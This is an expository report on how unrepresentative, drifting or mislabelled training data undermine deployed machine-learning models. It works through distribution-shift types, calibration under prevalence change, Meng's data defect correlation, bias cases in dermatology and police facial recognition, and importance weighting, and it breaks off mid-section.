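# Representativeness, temporal stability and bias in training data as threats to the validity of deployed machine-learning models

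## What it means for a deployed model to be valid

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule from examples instead of getting it from a programmer. A hospital that wants software to detect pneumonia collects old chest X-rays, records whether a physician diagnosed the disease in each case, and trains the model by running an algorithm that adjusts it until its outputs mostly match the diagnoses. The X-ray is the input, written x, and the diagnosis is the outcome or label, written y. Deployment begins when the hospital runs the trained model on new patients and somebody acts on the output.

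A model should be tested before deployment on data it was not trained on, because it can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. The usual method is a held-out test, which involves setting aside a random part of the data, training the model on the rest, and counting its errors on the part set aside. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fitted the same kind of model to subsets of data on 20,207 trauma patients, using four real predictors of death and ten that were pure noise. When they scored models from small subsets on the same patients used to train them, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A model built on all the data scored 0.815.

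A held-out test estimates only how well a model would do on more cases of the same sort. Applying that estimate to deployment assumes that the training data, the test data and the cases in deployment all come from one probability distribution. This means that the same sorts of case turn up in the same proportions, with the same link between input and outcome. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats this as the default assumption in machine learning. In symbols, the assumption is P = Q, where P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution. Any difference between them is called distribution shift, and distribution shift that happens over time is called drift.

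The assumption that training data match deployment data is almost never strictly true. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) points out that nearly every prediction task uses a model trained on past data to predict the future, so the open question is how much the two differ.

Training data can undermine a model's validity in three ways. They may not represent the cases the model will be used on, where "represent" means being suitable to stand in for a stated population for a stated purpose. The world may change after the data are collected. Or the labels and measurements may be systematically wrong. Deliberate data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data, is a different problem because the attacker can adapt to the developer's defences. Much of the evidence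 on all three threats comes from medicine, where researchers re-test models more often than in other fields, and the numbers may not apply to lending or policing.

### Validity belongs to a use

A deployed model is valid for a particular use to the extent that evidence supports relying on its output for that use. This definition adapts an account of validity from psychological testing, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies to machine learning. On this account, validity is a property of an interpretation or use of a score, not of the instrument that produced it. Someone who wants to rely on a score first states the inference they want to draw from it, then lists the conditions that would make the inference sound, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

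ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers long compared image classifiers. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, copying the original collection procedure as closely as they could, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The same ImageNet score therefore gives decent support to the claim that one model classifies images better than another, but poor support to a claim about what share of photographs a model will get wrong.

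Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion about medical models in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patient populations and measurement procedures differ between hospitals and change over time, so one good result shows only how a model performed at one place and time. They grant that good results from tens of locations would be reassuring, but not that they would guarantee anything about performance at the next.

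The case for a particular use of a model can fail on construct validity or on external validity. Construct validity concerns whether the quantity the model predicts measures what matters, and external validity concerns whether the model's performance carries over to other people, places and times.

Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial care about future crime, but nobody observes all crime, so developers train models on re-arrest. Re-arrest is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used as the training target in place of the one that matters. Coston and colleagues note that police arrest people of different races at different rates even for crimes that those groups commit about equally often. A model that looks accurate about re-arrest may therefore be quite inaccurate about crime, which is a failure of construct validity. To illustrate external validity, Coston and colleagues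 imagine a lender that builds a model of loan default on customers in one country and uses it in another. Even if default is the right target, the model's error rate in the first country may be a poor guide to its error rate in the second.

The two failures are independent. A model could predict re-arrest equally well in every city of a country and still be wrong about crime in all of them. P and Q might match perfectly in such a case, wrong labels included, so checking for distribution shift cannot establish construct validity. The problem is easier to miss when measurement is called prediction. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) observes that data scientists who estimate poverty from satellite images tend to say they are "predicting" poverty when they are measuring it, which draws attention to predictive scores and away from whether the measure is any good.

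### How P and Q can differ

Some notation makes external validity easier to handle. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the mix of inputs, p(y) is the frequency of each outcome, p(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given an input, and p(x|y) is the mix of inputs for a given outcome. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

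**Covariate shift** means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker and have less contrast, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed.

**Label shift** means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during an outbreak in January. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but a much larger share of patients has it in January.

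**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of labels given the input. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so the correct label for the same can depends on the region.

There is a wrinkle here that causes a good deal of confusion. During an outbreak a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, so p(y|x) moves under label shift too. What separates the two cases is why it moves. Under label shift the change follows by arithmetic from the new frequency of the disease, and anyone who knows that frequency can work it out. Under concept shift the link itself has altered, and as a rule only freshly labelled cases will show how. (Stricter definitions, such as those in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), also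 require p(x) to stay put before they speak of concept shift.)

The assumption that suits a problem depends partly on the direction of causation. Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work by Bernhard Schölkopf and others, associate covariate shift with predicting effects from causes and label shift with predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis means predicting a cause from its effects, since diseases produce symptoms.

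Some assumption about how the data changed is necessary, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* shows with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the pictures stay the same but every label flips, so that cats count as dogs and dogs as cats, someone who sees only the new pictures cannot tell that anything changed. Real shifts are less extreme, but they don't fit the definitions neatly. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the premise that real cases combine a change in the inputs with a change in p(y|x). *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* notes that a single difference in the criteria for including patients in two datasets may cause covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. These terms are best read as names for components of a change, all of which can occur at once in a given hospital.

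### Ranking, probability and the price of a rarer disease

How much a shift reduces performance depends on the measure, and this report mainly uses two. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called the c-statistic in medical papers) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model assigns a 20% risk of disease to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them will have it.

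A model can discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Halving every probability from a calibrated model keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but every predicted risk is then half what it should be. Something similar happened in practice with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that by the end of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average mortality of 7.6%, when 2.8% of patients died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline. A surgeon could still have used it to identify which patients were at higher risk, but would have misled patients by quoting its percentages.

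Label shift alone can greatly reduce a model's validity. Suppose, for example, that a test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of ill people, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of healthy people. Suppose also that it is used on 1,000 patients in a clinic where 10% are ill, and then on 1,000 in a clinic where 2% are.

| | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
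| Correct alarms (80% of the ill) | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 89% | 90% |

The test is the same in both clinics, but nearly half of its alarms are correct in the first and only about one in seven in the second. Overall accuracy is slightly higher in the second clinic because more of the people tested there are healthy, and the test classifies healthy people correctly more often than sick people. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think performance had improved.

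Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An alarm is 0.80/0.10 = 8 times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of illness by 8. In the first clinic, odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. In the second, odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, or 14%. If the software labels each alarm "47% risk", it is correct in the first clinic but badly miscalibrated in the second. AUROC is the same in both because it compares one ill person with one healthy person, so it does not depend on how many there are of each.

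In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) developed neural networks for 30 medical imaging tasks with a balanced test set, then made the classes in the deployment data increasingly unequal in size, up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and accuracy changed by as much as 0.18 in networks that had not been re-calibrated. AUROC held steady, as it more or less had to, because they created the imbalance by resampling, which leaves the images within each class unchanged.

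Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed model keeps its error rates within each class under pure label shift, because its output depends on the disease only through the image, and p(x|y) hasn't changed. But where a disease is rarer, the people who have it are often different too, so correcting for prevalence is necessary but may not be enough. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests mostly go wrong on people near the borderline between ill and healthy, and populations differ in how many such people they contain. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed sensitivity or specificity varying with prevalence. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study of clear-cut hospital cases and unrelated controls,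 but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in the general population. At a prevalence of 10%, the hospital figures imply that 78% of positive results are right, and the population figures imply 50%.

### Why a random held-out test misses all three threats

Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which a held-out score is a good estimate of a model's expected error: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. When these conditions hold, the test estimates the average error over P, measured against the recorded label y. The user of a deployed model needs the average error over Q, measured against the outcome that matters, which may differ from y. Drawing the test set at random doesn't correct for differences between P and Q or between the recorded label and the real outcome, and adding test data only makes the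 estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

A random held-out test has the same gaps as the dataset it is drawn from. If a hospital's records contain no children, neither half of a random split contains any. Such gaps can produce misleadingly high scores. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy controls. A model could have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because they differed in age, hormones, diet and alcohol consumption as well as in the disease. A random held-out test would have confirmed that result, because its healthy controls would have been students too.

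Random shuffling can even remove a mismatch between training and test data that researchers could have studied. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts how this happened with MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. In the older data that MNIST comes from, US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators pooled the two sources and redrew the split, which allowed a fair comparison between learning methods but removed the one test of whether a model trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students'.

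Random splitting also puts data from every month of collection into both the training and test sets. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 is therefore tested on data from the same years, and its score does not reflect what happened in 2021.

Labelling errors are worse, because a model can score higher on the test by reproducing them. Suppose a clinic's records wrongly list 20 of every 100 ill patients as healthy, and these patients are always of the same recognisable kind. A model that reproduces the records perfectly gets a perfect score on the held-out half but misses those patients, while a model that identified them correctly would score lower.

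Cross-validation and bootstrapping also test a model only on cases from the source that supplied its training data. Cross-validation rotates which part of the dataset serves as the test set, and bootstrapping draws repeated samples from the dataset. Collins and colleagues prefer both to a single random split in small datasets, for good statistical reasons. They also object to calling the two parts of a split "independent", because both come from the same source.

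Assessing P and Q requires data from outside the development set. External validation tests the finished model on data from a site or population that wasn't used to build it, and temporal validation tests it on data from a later period. Neither method tests construct validity if the new labels are recorded in the same faulty way as the old ones. For example, testing a re-arrest model in a second city can show that it predicts re-arrest there, but not whether it predicts reoffending.

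## What makes a dataset representative

People disagree about what allows a dataset to stand in for a population, and the word "representative" has at least four meanings in statistics and machine learning:

- Known inclusion probabilities: every member of the population had a known chance, above zero, of entering the sample.
- Miniature: each group has the same share of the sample as of the population.
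- Coverage: the sample contains enough members of every relevant group, in whatever proportions.
- Fitness for purpose: the sample supports the particular conclusion that somebody wants to draw from it.

A dataset can satisfy one of these and fail the others, so a developer who writes only that the training data are "representative" has told the reader very little.

### From Kiaer's barrels to machine learning

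*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the idea of a sample as a miniature of the population to Anders Kiaer, a Norwegian statistician who proposed in 1895 that governments could survey part of a population instead of counting all of it. One critic objected that calculation could not replace the observation of facts. Kiaer compared his sample to a small barrel and the population to a large one. He reasoned that if scoops taken in every direction from both barrels have the same composition, whatever else is found in the small barrel should also hold for the large one.

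No sample can match its population on every characteristic, so someone has to choose which ones matter. Matching on three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories means filling 54 cells in the right proportions. Adding ten yes-or-no characteristics would raise that to 55,296 cells, more than the number of people in most surveys.

In 1934 Jerzy Neyman avoided the problem by calling the sampling method representative, rather than the sample. The sample then need not have the same proportions as the population, provided the statistician knows each person's chance of selection. A survey can interview members of a small group at ten times the usual rate and then give each of them a tenth of the usual weight. However, the resulting estimates are correct only on average over many possible samples. The statistician Frederick Stephan remarked in 1939 that this offers "little aid and comfort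 to the victim of a poor draw".

By 1979 the word "representative" was so widely used that William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on what people meant by it. They found six uses: unsupported praise for the data, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population, and a vague term that the author then makes exact by describing the sampling method. They recommended the last. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) looked for the same uses in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two machine-learning conferences in 2021. Coverage appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, and the miniature in 14% and 31%. Between 6% and 9% of papers asserted without support that their data were representative. One dataset's documentation described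 passages from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

The idea of fitness for purpose draws heavily on a debate among epidemiologists. Some hold that an opinion poll needs a sample that resembles the population, while a study of what causes a disease needs comparable groups, not resemblance to the population. Others reply that describing a population is also science. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard agree with the first group that purpose matters, and conclude that a sample's representativeness can be judged only for a stated aim.

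Calling data representative is also a political claim that some people may speak for others. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds said they had looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, and they left Muncie's growing Black population out of their results. Newspapers treated the book as a portrait of the nation. A few years later George Gallup advertised his opinion polls as restoring the voice of ordinary people, but the polls probably included too few women, immigrants, African Americans and people on low incomes, in part because these people did not fit the pollsters' idea of a voter.

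People can object to the use of data on political grounds even when the data is accurate. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the full price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with census figures on mortality. Their opponents answered that death rates recorded so soon after slavery would change, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" is rarely enough on its own. A reader also needs to know whom the data represents, in what respect and for whose benefit.

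### A miniature and a covering sample compared

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the advantages and disadvantages of choosing a training sample for coverage rather than as a miniature of the population. They used US census records on 195,665 working Californians to train simple linear models that predict income from age, education, hours worked, sex, race and a few other characteristics. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the records for testing and drew training samples of 31,306 people from the rest.

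The miniature sample kept the Californian proportions of age, sex and race. A "density" sample was designed for coverage. People farther from their nearest neighbours in the data had a higher probability of being picked, so unusual people were more likely to get in. A third method, a determinantal point process, gave a higher probability to sets of people who differ from one another. The measure of racial coverage was entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is each race's share of the sample. It is zero if everyone belongs to one race and about 2.2 if nine races have equal shares. Entropy was 1.18 for the miniature sample and 1.82 for the density sample.

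The table gives results on the Californians set aside for testing. Its last two columns come from a version of the task in which the model predicts only whether someone earns more than $50,000. The gap is the difference between the shares of White and Native American high earners whom the model identifies. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the data.

| Training data | Mean squared error (log income) | Accuracy | Gap |
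|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 people | 0.791 | 76.7% | 30 points |
| Miniature | 0.792 | 76.7% | 32 points |
| Density sample | 0.832 | 75.6% | 25 points |
| Determinantal sample | 0.799 | 76.3% | 29 points |

The miniature did better within California, with almost the same error as the full data from a fifth of the people. The density sample raised error by about 5% but narrowed the gap. Outside California the ranking reversed. Across the 50 states and Puerto Rico, models trained on the Californian density sample had 4% lower error on average than those trained on the miniature, and they had lower error in 41 places. Samples drawn from Massachusetts gave a similar result.

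This is probably because a linear model has too few coefficients to fit everyone, so it fits the people who are most numerous in its training data. Density sampling gives more weight to people who are unusual in California, some of whom are common elsewhere. This would also explain why the gap was about the same with the full data, which has five times as many people in the same proportions, as with the miniature. A more flexible model might show a smaller trade-off.

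Wider coverage doesn't guarantee balanced groups or a better model. Density sampling helps a minority only if its members have unusual values for the recorded features, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite work in which sampling for visually diverse images did not reliably improve the balance of men and women. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) compared measures of diversity on 108,076 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Most measures based on the images or on patient records correlated only weakly with the AUROC of models trained on the X-rays. Models trained on images from just one of the hospital's two scanners did considerably worse, but including both led to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data were collected.

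### How a tiny selection effect ruins a huge sample

Many datasets contain whoever happened to visit a hospital, answer a survey or use an app, so they are neither random samples nor designed for coverage. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng derived an identity that shows how little a dataset's size can make up for this when the aim is to estimate an average.

Number the members of a population from 1 to N. Let G be the quantity of interest for each person, and let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The dataset has n people, a fraction f = n/N of the population. Its mean is the sum of R × G divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by N turns them into averages over the whole population:

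sample mean = avg(RG) / avg(R)

Since avg(R) = f, subtracting the population mean, avg(G), gives the error:

error = [avg(RG) − avg(R) avg(G)] / avg(R) = cov(R, G) / f

A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)), because R takes only the values 0 and 1. Writing ρ for the correlation between R and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G:

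error = ρ × √(f(1−f)) / f × σ = ρ × √((N−n)/n) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly being in the dataset is correlated with the value of G across the whole population. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the data were collected, as long as the recorded values are right.

Meng applies the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that 1% of about 230 million eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, say whether they will vote for Donald Trump. (N−n)/n is then 99, and σ is 0.5 if the true split is even. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 by comparing a large election survey with the actual result. The error is therefore −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −0.025, so the survey puts Trump's support about 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of m people has a standard error of 0.5/√m, which equals 0.025 when m is about 400, so the 2.3 million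 responses estimate Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as 400 random ones.

A correlation of −0.005 is very small. In this example, it arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else does. An analyst who treated the responses as a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point, but the true value would lie about 76 standard errors from the estimate. Meng warns that larger datasets make analysts more confident in such wrong estimates.

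Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely small. In a simple random sample, the typical size of ρ is 1/√(N−1), which is about 0.00007 for the American electorate and smaller for larger populations. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. The error then grows with the square root of the population, relative to the error of a random sample of the same size.

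Size does help once a dataset includes most of the population. Meng compares administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey that samples 1% of it and has a 60% response rate. The records give the better average unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, that threshold falls to about 13 times.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, since everyone in it has R = 1. Meng could estimate it for the election only because the votes were eventually counted. The value of ρ also depends on G, so the same records may be excellent for estimating average age and useless for estimating average income. This dependence expresses fitness for purpose mathematically. Weighting the responses can reduce the correlation, as Meng (2022) explains in *Comments by Xiao-Li Meng on “Statistical inference with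 non-probability survey samples”*, but this requires good information about who was likely to respond.

### Test accuracy is an average too

Meng's identity applies to model testing. Let G be the model's loss on each case, for example 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. With this 0/1 loss, the population average of G is the model's true error rate, and the test-set average is the error rate the developer reports. The reported rate minus the true rate is ρ × √((N−n)/n) × σ, where ρ is now the correlation between being in the test set and being a case the model gets wrong.

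Suppose a hospital group has a million X-rays and a model that misreads 10% of them. It tests the model on 100,000 of the images. Staff tend to leave out blurred or ambiguous images because they are hard to label, and the model tends to misread the same ones. As a result, the test set includes 8.2% of the images the model misreads and 10.2% of those it reads correctly, so ρ is −0.02. Since √((N−n)/n) is 3 and σ is 0.3, the error is −0.02 × 3 × 0.3 = −0.018. The measured error rate is 8.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the true rate is 10%. A random test set of about 280 images would have been about as accurate.

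The identity concerns averages and does not by itself bound the error of a learned model. It applies to testing because the model is already fixed, so each case has a definite loss whether or not it is in the test set. In training, the model depends on which cases are in the data, so a different sample would produce a different model with different losses. Meng leaves individual prediction to a later paper and says that finding an equivalent measure for quantities other than averages is an open problem.

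A dataset can therefore be a bad test set but a decent training set. The density samples of Californians were far from a miniature of the state's population, and an unweighted estimate of average income from one of them could have been badly wrong. The models trained on them still predicted Californian incomes with only 5% more error. To report average accuracy, a developer needs a test set with known inclusion probabilities or one close to a miniature. For training, coverage may matter more, especially if the model will be used elsewhere.

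### A perfect random sample with too few people to learn from

In a simple random sample of 1,000 people from a population in which 1% belong to a minority, every person has the same known probability of inclusion. If the sample happens to contain exactly 10 members of the minority, it is also a perfect miniature of the population with respect to that group.

Suppose a model is trained to detect a disease that affects 5% of people and looks different in a minority group. If a sample of 1,000 people includes 10 from that group, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 10 has the disease, in which case the model can't learn from the sample what the disease looks like in the group. Testing on 10 people from the group would also give an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If the model classifies 9 of them correctly, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly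 100%. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because being 40 points less accurate for the minority would lower it by only 0.4 points.

The sample is fine for estimating how common the disease is in the whole population, but it lacks the coverage needed to build a diagnostic model that has to work for everyone. Chasalow and Levy note that researchers use "representation bias" both for a sample with the wrong proportions and for a group too small for the model to serve well. This sample has only the second problem, but it is serious. Collecting data from more members of the minority would fix the coverage but make the sample's proportions differ from the population's. That is harmless as long as the developer records the sampling rates and can weight the results to correct for the difference.

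### Judging representativeness by results

*Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at how a model performs on each group instead of at the make-up of its training data. In the practical version of the definition, one picks a performance measure M and calculates M(S) − M(P), the model's score on a group S minus its score on the whole population P. The model passes for that group if the difference is within a tolerance set by experts for the task.

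Researchers trained five standard neural networks to separate malignant from benign skin lesions using HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia. HAM10000 does not record skin tone, but they estimated that darker skin makes up about 5% of the dataset. They considered this roughly proportionate given how much rarer skin cancer is in darker-skinned people. They then tested the networks on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, of which 107 showed lighter skin and 58 showed darker skin.

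All five networks had much lower precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) on darker skin than on lighter skin. ResNet50, the most accurate, had a precision of 90% on lighter skin and 48% on darker skin. Its precision over all 165 images was 78%, so its predictive representativity, the group's precision minus the overall precision, was about +12 points for lighter skin and −30 points for darker skin.

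Much of this gap arises because cancer was more common among the lesions on lighter skin. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin. At that lower rate, ResNet50's precision on darker skin would have been only about 60% even with the sensitivity and specificity it had on lighter skin. The difference in cancer rates therefore accounts for roughly 30 of the 41 points.

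The remaining evidence of a real difference is weaker. ResNet50 detected 89% of cancers on lighter skin and 79% on darker skin, and correctly classified 71% and 59% of benign lesions, respectively. It did worse on darker skin by both measures, but with so few images either difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.10 for each). Another network, MobileNetV2, detected slightly more of the cancers on darker skin and raised many more false alarms. Low precision indicates false alarms, although the study's introduction treats it as a sign of missed cancers.

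The study also does not show that the shortage of darker skin in HAM10000 caused the difference. The Colombian images differ from the training images in other ways, such as country and clinic, and Morales-Forero and colleagues did not train a comparison network on more images of darker skin. They are still right that proportionate training data do not guarantee equal performance, so someone has to measure performance in each group. But the choice of M matters a great deal. If M is precision, a model can fail for a group simply because the group is healthier.

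### Unequal error rates in police facial recognition

A higher error rate for one group doesn't necessarily mean that the training data contained too few people from that group, though people often conclude that it does. Tests of British police software show why. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. Software from Cognitec compares a photograph of an unknown person with the stored ones and returns the most similar.

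*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test of facial recognition software with photographs of 401 volunteers. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 images, mostly custody photographs. It designed this collection for coverage, with about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or White).

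When the software always returned its best match, it found the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences appeared when the laboratory set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software returns nobody. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the collection, using a strict threshold of 0.9, and how often it returned a match for people who were not, using a looser threshold of 0.8.

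| | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 | False matches, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 5.5% |

The false-match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

These results show that the software works unequally at those settings, but they don't show which photographs Cognitec trained it on, and the laboratory does not discuss them. A shortage of Asian faces in training would not easily explain the Asian results, because the software found Asian people more reliably than anyone else. It may instead give higher similarity scores to all pairs of Asian faces, whether or not they show the same person, so that more correct and more false matches pass a common threshold. The software seems to have more real difficulty telling Black people's faces apart, since it made fewer correct matches and more false ones for them. Too few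 training images could cause this, but so could poor lighting or exposure. To find out, someone would have to retrain the software on a different mix of faces and keep everything else the same.

Equal error rates would not show that the training data were representative, either. With the same training data, the software made no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.9. The people who run the system choose the threshold, and they have other aims besides equality. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

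The Home Office says it has bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias* reports that the laboratory also tested software from another company, Idemia, and found no differences between demographic groups.

The balanced test included equal numbers from each group, which allowed comparisons between groups but didn't give the average error rate in police work, because police don't search for each group equally often. At a threshold of 0.7, the software returned somebody in 34% of searches for people who were not in the collection. The figure fell to 15% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the census, and to 13% when it used the ethnic and sex mix of people arrested. Reweighting cannot correct for image quality. The volunteers' photographs were mostly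 sharp and well posed, while police often search with stills from security cameras and doorbells, so error rates in real investigations could be quite different.

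## Why accuracy falls on a new population

A model that does well in one city may do badly in another because the second city has more of the cases the model always got wrong, has kinds of case that the training data lacked, or has different outcomes for familiar cases. Medical models often lose accuracy at new hospitals, and the lower score alone does not show which of these is the cause. The cause matters because reweighting old records takes little work, while labelling new ones can take months or years.

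### Reweighting the training data

Covariate shift leaves p(y|x) alone, so each training record is still a correct example of how outcomes follow from inputs. The data just contain too many records of some kinds and too few of others. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each record

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

times, where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of the input x in training and in deployment. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the idea to a paper that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000.

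To see why it works, let L(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x. Its average loss in deployment is

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by its weight. A developer can therefore use old labelled records and new unlabelled ones to estimate the error in deployment, or to train a new model to reduce it.

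Reweighting the training data to match deployment works only under two conditions. First, the expected loss L(x) for a given input x must be the same in training and deployment, which an unchanged p(y|x) guarantees. Second, every kind of case found in deployment must also occur in the training data, because missing records can't be reweighted. Unlabelled deployment data give some warning that a kind of case is missing, but detecting a change in p(y|x) requires labels.

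Suppose a lender has repayment records on 900 urban and 100 rural customers, and plans to use its model in a region where half the customers are rural. To match that mix, the lender weights each urban record by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rural record by 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the model is wrong about 10% of urban and 30% of rural customers, its error rate is 12% on the original records and 20% on the reweighted ones, and the lender should expect the 20% rate in the new region.

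Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the quirks of 100 rural customers now decide half of it. The effective sample size measures the damage:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360

The 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 360 records drawn at random from the new region. With 990 urban records and 10 rural ones, the figure would be about 40.

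Developers can regain some precision by accepting some bias. Shimodaira suggested raising every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the rural records in this example carry 25% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the effective sample size rises to 800. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best λ depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as the noise in the outcomes and the accuracy of the weights.

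Counting urban and rural customers is easy, but nobody can count p(x) and q(x) directly when each record has dozens of columns. A domain classifier gets around this. The developer pools the training and deployment inputs, ignores the outcomes, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell which source each record came from. Let π(x) be its probability that a record came from deployment. If the two sources supply equally many records, then

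w(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x))

In the lender's case, the pool would contain 900 urban records from training and 500 from the new region, so the odds that an urban record is from the new region are 500 to 900, or 0.56. The odds for a rural record are 500 to 100, or 5. These odds equal the earlier weights. If the sources differ in size, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of training records divided by the number of deployment records.

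*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a sufficiently good domain classifier yields usable weights if the developer caps the largest ones. Without a cap, a training record to which the classifier assigns a 99.9% probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of 999 and can outweigh hundreds of others. Such extreme weights are especially likely in tables with many columns, because each column gives the classifier another way to distinguish training records from deployment records. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends selecting features before weighting, because fewer columns can mean a larger effective sample. However, the developer may drop the column that keeps p(y|x) stable.

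### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

Cai and colleagues use a domain classifier to work out which repair a failing model needs. Their method, DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"), requires enough labelled deployment cases to test the model, but not necessarily enough to train a new one. In their main example, a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland.

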